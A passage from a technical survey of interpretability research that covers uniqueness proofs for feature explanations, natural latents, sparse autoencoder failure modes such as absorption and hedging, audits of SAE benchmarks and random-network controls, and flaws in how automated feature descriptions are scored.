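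Circular arrangements, like that of the days of the week, may not be another exception. Peng and colleagues think they fit the theory, and found that small sets of ordinary SAE features traced out curves for dates and colours.

### Tests that almost anything can pass

Other proofs show what happens when the restrictions are too weak. An early case concerns a search for what a language model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that represents truth without using any labelled answers. It takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If the two probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the probe should satisfy p⁺ = 1 − p⁻, so the training loss includes

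[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]².

A second term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. The hope was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can minimize the loss used by contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a model's knowledge without labels. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" version of a question and 0 to the "no" version if the question mentions a banana, and do the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never uncertain, so the loss is zero. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues also found settings in which such methods picked out another prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expected later unsupervised methods to have similar problems, such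 as failing to separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

Intervening on the network seems to offer a stricter test, but it also depends on a restriction. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and checks whether changing part of the network has the same effect as changing a variable in the algorithm. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm would record whether the first or second name is repeated and then output the other name. To look for this variable, the researcher learns a reversible map from the activation to a new set of coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. The researcher then replaces these coordinates with their values from a sentence in which the first name is repeated, reverses the map, and runs the rest of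 the network. If the network now outputs "Kristi", the swap has had the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between essentially any network and any algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons for the algorithm's variables. Under the first assumption, the activation still contains all the information about the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the answer itself and change the activation to one that makes the network output that answer.

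Such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. In untrained language models, swaps made with a flexible nonlinear map succeeded 100% of the time on sentences like the one about the mango. In a model with 410 million weights, the nonlinear map's success rate stayed near 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

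Even when a perfect map exists, training may not find it, and the map may not work on new cases. One algorithm for a different task never scored much above 50%, probably because the map was too small. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it scored low. They suggest that such analyses should give more weight to generalisation, since a map that has memorised its training cases reveals little about the network.

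Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many valid explanations without using such flexible maps. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different algorithms can compute this, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers found 85 parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. Each part had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions matched one of them perfectly. They found 159 such places, with matches for both algorithms.

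The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because less of the network was free to vary. These networks are very small, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They note that the lack of a unique explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

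Choosing the simplest explanation does not always work, because two explanations can be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two neurons, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The two simplest explanations are that A alone produces the behaviour and that B alone does. They differ only in which neuron they use, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. Further interventions rule out both. If we set A to 0 when the input is 1, the output stays at 1, which contradicts the explanation that uses only A. Setting B to 0 rules out the other in the same way, leaving the explanation that includes both neurons.

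### Natural latents

Unlike the atomic theory, John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents does not assume that concepts are directions. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into those of another agent that makes the same predictions but may explain them differently. A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Given two observations, X₁ and X₂, a latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

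- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

In an example from *Natural Latents*, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones. Bob then adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent for the two pictures because they are visible in both, and someone who knows them learns nothing about Bob's purple lines from Alice's.

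Suppose the first agent's latent exactly meets the redundancy condition and the second agent's exactly meets the mediation condition. Once we fix the second agent's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But the first agent's latent can be calculated from either of them with the same result, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So fixing the second agent's latent also fixes the first agent's, which means the first is a function of the second. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, without further assumptions, the two conditions are also necessary to guarantee translation, and that the results still hold when there are small errors in the conditions.

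This gives a reason to reject some gerrymandered categories. For example, the two observations could be the first and second halves of a passage, which we assume for simplicity share only their topic. Either half is usually enough to tell whether the passage is "legal text or marmalade", so the category meets the redundancy condition. It fails mediation because, among passages in the category, a first half about oranges makes a second half about sugar much more likely. Splitting the category into legal text and marmalade removes this dependence.

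Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Two thermometers in a room agree because of the room's temperature, which satisfies mediation, but neither reading gives the temperature exactly, so redundancy fails. With two groups of 1,000 thermometers, where each thermometer is off by about 1 degree at random, either group's average is accurate to about 0.03 degrees, and redundancy nearly holds. Natural latents should therefore be most common where many parts of the world carry the same information. *Natural Latents* gives a gas's average energy and the general properties of dogs as examples.

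The theorem fixes the information in a latent but not its format. Alice's green lines could be recorded as pairs of endpoints or as positions, lengths and angles, and each version is a function of the other. This leaves much more freedom than Theorem 1 of the atomic theory, which fixes every direction. The result also doesn't show that a network represents natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent them, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, but their argument is informal.

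### Whether the restrictions are justified

Each proof of uniqueness depends on a restriction that the data alone do not supply. The atomic theory allows only sparse sums of directions. Lewis needed a privileged language for measuring the length of a definition, and here the linear structure of the activation space serves as that language. If we allowed any reversible change of coordinates, a sparse code could become a dense one, and comparing lengths would be meaningless.

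Linear descriptions have some independent support. The next layer of a network usually begins with a linear step, so it can use linearly accessible features directly. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps also improved as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were as good before training as after it. They say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

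Sparsity seems reasonable for topics, since any one text is about only a few. It is less obvious for grammar, tone or position, which are present in some form in every text. An SAE's sparse codes are weak evidence of sparsity because SAEs are trained to produce them. Better evidence would come from testing predictions that could fail. Peng and colleagues derived several such predictions and tested them on SAEs of many sizes.

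Even if every assumption of the atomic theory held, an atom could still be an arbitrary category. If a network used one direction for both legal text and marmalade and didn't otherwise distinguish them, "legal text or marmalade" would be an atom. The theorem would show only that every equally short description of the activations includes it. Natural latents come closer to testing whether a category is natural because they concern patterns in the world. But someone has to choose which parts of the world to compare, and the theorem about natural latents doesn't help with that choice.

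## Experiments with known features and with random controls

Without a list of true features, researchers can still test a method in two ways. They can build artificial activations from features they chose and check whether the method finds those features. They can also apply the method where there are no learned features to find, such as in a network with random weights, and check whether it still seems to succeed.

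### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues ran the first kind of test with 3,200 planted features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. The researchers gave their SAEs the correct settings, 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time. They then compared each planted feature with the nearest decoder direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

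In the easy version, every planted feature was equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. In the more realistic version, the most common features could be about 20,000 times as common as the rarest. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

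This was hard to see from the reconstructions. In the realistic version, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so an SAE can reconstruct most of an activation from the wrong features. The bias towards common features is less surprising, since Peng and colleagues' recovery principle predicts it.

The low recovery rates are harder to interpret for real networks. The researchers planted 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have that ratio, but the ratio doesn't determine how much the features overlap. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. At the same ratio in a Gemma-2-2B layer, with 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the figure is about 0.09. The planted features are therefore much harder to tell apart than random directions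 in the Gemma layer would be. Garg and colleagues' results suggest that a linear encoder may also be unable to read 20 active features accurately from 100 dimensions. TopK's success in the easy version shows that the directions can still be found.

### Absorption

These planted features occurred independently of one another, which real features rarely do. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a case where one feature implies another. They planted four features at right angles, one present in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each, and trained an SAE with four features. When the planted features were independent, the SAE found all four perfectly. The researchers then made the second planted feature occur only together with the first. The SAE's first feature still had the right decoder direction, but it no longer activated when the second planted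 feature was present. The decoder direction of the SAE's second feature became the sum of the first two planted directions. The other two features were unaffected.

This is feature absorption, as in the example of punctuation and commas, and the paper proves that it lowers the loss.

The feature for words starting with S that is silent on "short" comes from the same study. It belongs to an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and it looks good by ordinary standards, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's activity that is correct, with recall, the share of correct cases on which it is active. A perfect score is 1.)

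To find out whether the more specific feature for "short" had taken over the information about spelling, the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and removed one feature at a time. Removing the "short" feature damaged the answer far more than removing any other. But when they first subtracted the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, removing it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much in the S direction as the main feature did, but it was about five times as strong, so the two contributed roughly the same amount in that direction.

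Anyone who looked only at the passages where the main feature was most active would see a clean category and miss the examples where the feature should activate but doesn't. The study found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Its detection rule is conservative because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the rule to partial absorption and to absorption by several features.

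Absorption is different from ordinary splitting. In an example of splitting, Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with separate features for words beginning with a lower-case l and an upper-case L. Both categories are easy to state, and neither has an arbitrary exception. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' suggestion that some absorption should disappear as dictionaries grow, but only if the SAE also allows enough features to be active at once.

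### Hedging

An SAE whose dictionary is too small can learn a mixture of concepts, because the mixture can give a lower loss than the direction of any one concept. In an invented example, 40 inputs mention animals and 10 of these also mention dogs. "Animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), so 30 activations are (1, 0) and 10 are (1, 1). An SAE with one feature could use (1, 0), which would reconstruct the 30 perfectly but miss the dog component of the other 10, for a total squared error of 10. If it used the mixture (0.96, 0.28) instead, the squared error would be 0.078 on each of the 30 and 0.462 on each of the 10, for a total of about 7.

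Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found such mixtures in trained one-feature SAEs and named the problem hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in the hierarchical case, because the tilted feature is active on exactly the same inputs as the pure one. When the two planted features only tended to occur together, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When they tended to exclude each other, the learned feature included a negative amount of the second, and the penalty made no difference.

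To look for hedging in SAEs for real language models, the researchers took a trained SAE, added 64 features, and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old features had contained parts of concepts that the new features now represented, the extra training should remove those parts from the old features. They measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. The effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer and much smaller in the largest dictionary, which had 65,536, but every SAE showed it.

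| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for few active features | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Result | A feature is silent on some members of its category | A feature's direction includes part of another concept |

Changing the size of the dictionary therefore reduces one problem but worsens the other. The Matryoshka design has the same tradeoff because its innermost group of features is in effect a very small SAE. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by weighting the groups differently, but this eliminated neither problem.

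Hedging is consistent with the recovery principle, on which even a small dictionary should often find true features. The principle predicts only a direction close to the true one, and (0.96, 0.28) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "animal". It also assumes that no feature implies another. A small tilt matters little for recognising animals, but steering with this direction would also add some "dog".

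### A larger test with the complications included

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines hierarchy and correlation in one large artificial data set with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does. Two children of the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", never occur together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer features than the models themselves.

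The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, detected the planted features its own features matched with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information that a linear method could read but the SAEs did not fully recover. Allowing more features to be active raised recall but lowered precision.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature quality. Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite reconstructing badly, while matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions and poor features. A matching pursuit SAE picks the feature with the highest score, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. When the researchers packed the planted features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed better, but their features matched the planted ones less well. The other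 designs reconstructed worse. More overlap between the planted features seems to give the search more ways to fill in the remainder with the wrong features.

The ranking of designs isn't settled. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on this data set. TopK came first, with an average similarity of 0.64 between planted and learned features at 20 active features, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. Results from planted features evidently depend on more than the design, and the two groups used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also did not include TopK.

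All these experiments build each activation as a sum of directions, so they assume the linear representation hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this assumption and treat their benchmark as a minimum standard, because an SAE design that fails when the hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good reply to the claim that SAEs fall short only because networks are not linear. It is less convincing as a prediction about real models, because artificial data could be harder than real data in some other way. They set the overlap between features to the level they estimate a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features such a model has. A perfect score also would not show that a design works on concepts a network represents nonlinearly.

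### Auditing the tests for real models

Researchers cannot count recovered features in a real model, so they use indirect measures. SAEBench has become the standard collection of these measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited the six SAEBench measures of general quality. The last column shows how much each score varied when Chanin reran the measure five times on one SAE with different random seeds (the standard deviation as a share of the average).

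| Measure | What a high score means | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A classifier that sees only k features can identify a labelled concept, such as a language (5 data sets) | 1.2% (k = 1) |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 data sets and a more careful procedure for fitting the classifier | 0.2% (k = 1) |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing the features for a misleading cue, such as gender, stops a biased classifier from relying on it | 4.4% (10 features removed) |
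| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the features for one class, such as a profession, damages the classifier for that class and not the others | 23% (50 features removed) |
| Automated interpretation | A language model can predict from a feature's description where it is active | 0.5% |
| RAVEL | Changing some features alters one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, and leaves other facts alone | 0.2% |

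A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also followed the scores during training and tested three of the measures on planted features, where the truth is known. SCR and TPP failed both tests. With 500 features removed, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The planted-feature test included an ideal SAE made from the true features. At SCR's standard setting of 10 features, this ideal SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, SCR's correlation with the recovery of true directions was −0.64. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.03). Strangely, the correlation was higher (0.42) when the test used planted features that the SAE was too small to include. Chanin recommends using neither measure.

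Sparse probing did better. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with recovery for concepts made at least partly of features within the SAE's reach. But the scores can approach the maximum even when recovery is imperfect. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE identified single planted features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not test automated interpretation or RAVEL this way, because artificial activations do not come from any text.

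The sae-probes variant was the most reliable measure overall, but it did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the versions by clearly more than the noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best with each seed. If a researcher tests a small improvement only once on such measures, the result may be due to chance.

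### Freezing part of the autoencoder

A test can also be too easy, in which case an SAE that has learned little will pass it. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by training SAEs on real activations with one part held at random values. In the frozen-decoder version, the features' directions never change. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that decide when each feature is active stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where causal editing is the RAVEL score:

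| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one feature) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Full training usually helps, but often only slightly. In the paper's main comparison, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 against the best baseline's 0.87 for automated interpretation, 0.72 against 0.69 for probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 for causal editing. The best baseline was chosen separately for each measure, and no single baseline matched all three of these baseline scores. The researchers also tested two SAE designs on three layers from two models, with three random seeds each. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

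When an SAE with random directions scores almost as well as a trained one, a high score is not good evidence that training found the right directions. But the trained SAE's directions may still be better than random.

The baselines still learn a good deal. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn when each feature should be active, and both automated interpretation and probing depend only on that. The soft-frozen version has even more freedom, because its decoder directions can also move within a limit. If we take a feature's starting direction as the first axis and some true feature as the second, the direction (0.8, 0.6) is within the limit. Its similarity to the true feature is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given true feature lying inside the permitted regions is below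 10^-315, but a learned direction can be useful without matching the true one that closely.

The frozen encoder is a stricter control, because random weights largely determine when its features are active. Its features were much less interpretable than those of the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% scored above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5), while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64 is probably due in part to its large number of features, since a few of 73,728 random patterns will fit almost any concept.

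A tie can also occur because a measure is too insensitive to detect a difference. Chanin estimates that two single runs of one-feature probing must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. For causal editing, RAVEL averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving others unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of zero and probed at chance level, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

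Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines with the same settings and report the gap on each measure. Chanin's audit describes the frozen baselines as complementary to its own approach. The baselines also show that success on planted features may carry over poorly to real activations. TopK did far better than the other designs on planted features, but on real activations its frozen versions were as competitive as theirs.

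### Randomising the network

Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also made random versions of each model, some with the starting weights from before training and others with new random weights of the same overall scale. In many settings, the SAEs for the random versions got interpretation and reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained model.

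A further control suggests that the descriptions were meaningful. When Heap and colleagues gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared, interpretation scores fell to about chance. In an ordinary random network, a token always enters as the same list of numbers. If the inputs are sparse sums, x = Dz, then multiplying them by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse list z. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "tennis" in a random network, and the description "the word tennis" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make activations sparser than their inputs. They leave open whether this matters more than the sparsity already present in the inputs.

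The features themselves did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there stand for more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, and most features responded to only one or a few tokens. The average interpretation scores looked alike because a correct explanation such as "the word tennis" scores as high as a correct "legal text".

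Earlier evidence was less discouraging. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretation scores clearly separated trained single-layer models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smaller models than in their larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because a word is usually both rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The current title attributes the problem to the metrics, which fits the evidence better, since the paper does not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

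### The dead salmon and false discoveries

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. It had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a similar test on a randomised version of BERT, an early language model. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many components of its activations for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Several passed the usual 5% threshold. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it would not remove the classifier's success, because a random network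 still passes on some information about the words in a review. That success shows only that a classifier can work out sentiment from the activations, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network itself does.

The paper therefore recommends comparing every finding with a suitable random control. Randomising all the weights shows whether training matters, while randomising one block shows whether that block matters. Such controls can take little compute, because even with only 20 random versions, the chance that the real network beats them all by luck is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. But the paper also calls beating a random control a low bar, since several incompatible explanations of the same network can all do it.

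SAEs have so many features that testing each one separately can produce many false discoveries. If none of 32,768 features were related to sentiment, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 1,600 apparent discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical method called knockoffs. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. The researcher then trains a classifier on the originals and copies together. Each feature's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight.

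If a feature tells us nothing further about the label, it is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with scores below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have scores above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the share of false discoveries one is willing to accept. Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in an SAE for a small Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With q at 0.1, the method selected 129 features. For the rule to allow this, no more than 11 features can have had scores as far below zero as the threshold was above it.

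The method guarantees only that false discoveries will make up at most 10% on average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false. The guarantee also depends on making the copies correctly. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features' strengths followed a bell curve, but SAE features are never negative and many are zero most of the time. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but the method cannot establish this because it limits false discoveries, not missed ones. For instance, if two features carry the same information, the classifier may use only one of them.

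"Real" in the title means that a feature helps predict the label when the other features are available. A feature can meet this standard even if the network never uses it. The method could also select features from an SAE trained on a random network, since the activity of those features can help predict sentiment.

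## Checking the descriptions given to features

Automated methods return directions without names. People and language models then describe them, usually with a short phrase such as "legal text". A sound feature can get a bad description, so evaluators usually check how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

### Where descriptions come from

Early methods named features from a fixed list. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) matched units of an image classifier with concepts that people had outlined in photographs. The procedure was explicit and easy to repeat, but a unit that responded to something nobody had outlined got a misleading name or none.

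No collection of labelled text covers everything that a language model's features might stand for, so researchers gather the passages on which a feature is most active, highlight the active words, and look for what they have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests misspellings.

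People typically do this for about a hundred features, but an SAE may have 262,144. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human readers to do this for individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. SAE researchers adopted the method, and Paulo and colleagues later applied it to millions of features.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

To score a description, researchers give it to a second language model, the scorer, which uses it to predict the feature's activity. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. If the true values for five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) and the predictions are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), the correlation is 0.97. Doubling every prediction would not change the correlation, so the score reflects the pattern of activity and not its absolute strength.

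In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and says whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marks are on active tokens if the feature is active in the passage, and on arbitrary tokens if it isn't. A common score for both tests is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected),

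which is 0.5 for guessing.

The invented feature from earlier, which is active on 1,000 legal passages and 40 marmalade recipes out of 10,000 passages, shows how detection works. Suppose the test uses 100 activating passages, 96 legal and 4 recipes, and 100 passages on which the feature is inactive. Suppose also that half of the legal passages are contracts, 5 of the inactive passages are company reports or similar documents, and the scorer applies every description perfectly.

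| Description | Activating passages accepted | Other passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "legal text or marmalade" | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| "legal text" | 96 | 100 | 0.98 |
| "formal documents" | 96 | 95 | 0.955 |
| "contracts" | 48 | 100 | 0.74 |

"Legal text" is slightly too narrow, which lowers its score by only 0.02. "Formal documents" is much too broad, but it still scores 0.955 because few random passages are formal documents. In the full sample of 10,000 passages, about 448 of its predictions of activity would be wrong, nearly a third of the total.

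The test penalises "contracts" only because the activating passages include other kinds of legal text. If the researcher had used only the 100 passages with the strongest activity, and these were all contracts, "contracts" would have scored 1.00. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by taking examples from four bands of activation strength. To catch descriptions that are too broad, the researcher can use inactive passages that more closely resemble the activating ones. If all 100 inactive passages were company reports, "formal documents" would score 0.48 and "legal text" would still score 0.98.

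### High scores without the description

A scorer might also do well for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their descriptions and scores. Each example there is a 17-token extract, cut so that the feature's strongest activity usually falls on the central, ninth token. That token is therefore almost always marked in activating examples, but almost never in the others, because of how the software chooses which positions to mark in them.

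One can therefore pass the test without reading the descriptions, by answering "yes" if the centre token is marked. For 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838 on the same examples.

The rule's score of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of the marks, which Neuronpedia did not store. Chen rebuilt them from the website's code but had to infer which version of the code had produced them. If the marks in inactive examples were placed completely at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly outperform the language models. A second rule, which scored 0.969, avoids this problem by using only the number of marks. Activating examples averaged 1.9 marks, and the others averaged 3.6.

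Simulation tests can have a similar flaw. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the files OpenAI released begin with the five passages that produced the strongest activity. Predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 cannot have used this shortcut because it did not see the order of the passages.

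It is less clear whether the fuzzing scorers used the cues available to them. For 50 of the features, Chen checked the examples where the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer. The three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating examples with an unmarked centre, and rejected all 5 inactive examples with a marked one. This suggests that they were not following the centre mark, but there were only 16 such examples per scorer. They tended to do better on features for which the counting rule worked well, so they may have relied partly on the number of marks.

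As a control, Chen built new simulation tests for 49 features from ordinary web text, with the strongest token at a random position. The best rule based on position alone now had a correlation of 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, reached 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 when they were shuffled among the features. For an open model with 8 billion weights, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features.

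Jev also ranked the features similarly on the old and new examples (a rank correlation of 0.73), so Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts had changed which features look best. The level of the score is less informative, because a balanced accuracy of 0.838 is little evidence of a good description when counting marks gives 0.969 on the same test. Researchers can correct for this by also reporting the score for shuffled descriptions and for the best rule that uses no description, much as they compare SAEs with random baselines.

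### One description for many features

An accurate description may not distinguish one feature from another. Suppose half of the 1,000 legal passages are contracts and half are court opinions, and one feature is active on exactly the contracts and another on exactly the court opinions. Labelling both features "legal text" would give each a detection score of about 0.97, even though they are never active on the same passage.

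*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines repeated labels among 722 SAE features from two language models. Researchers had labelled the features by hand for an earlier study. They used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was given to 101 features. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supplied 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

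Some of this repetition is harmless. The "plural nouns" features came from 18 different places in the two models, and a model may represent plurals in several layers, so the same label could be correct each time. Nearly all of the most common labels also concern grammar, so a more varied sample of features would probably contain fewer repeats. But some labels left out differences that the researchers recorded in their notes. For example, one "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra, and another in scientific writing and code.

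McCann expects automated descriptions to have at least as many repeats, but did not test any. The paper proposes a stricter test that compares each feature with the features whose activity is most similar. The scorer would see one text on which only the first feature is active and one on which only the second is, and would choose which better fits the first feature's description. For the contract feature, "legal text" would score about 0.5 on this test and "contracts" would score 1. The test needs roughly 32 times as many judgements as detection, and McCann has not run it. Another proposal, dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same label, would take less computation but seems too crude, because it would divide the score of an accurate "plural nouns" label by 101.

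### Settings that change the score

Description scores also have to be repeatable if researchers are to use them to choose between SAE designs or pick out good features. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using about 250 features at a time from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if the same features keep getting high scores and near 0 if a feature's score under one setting doesn't help predict its score under another. Each cell in the table gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

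| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
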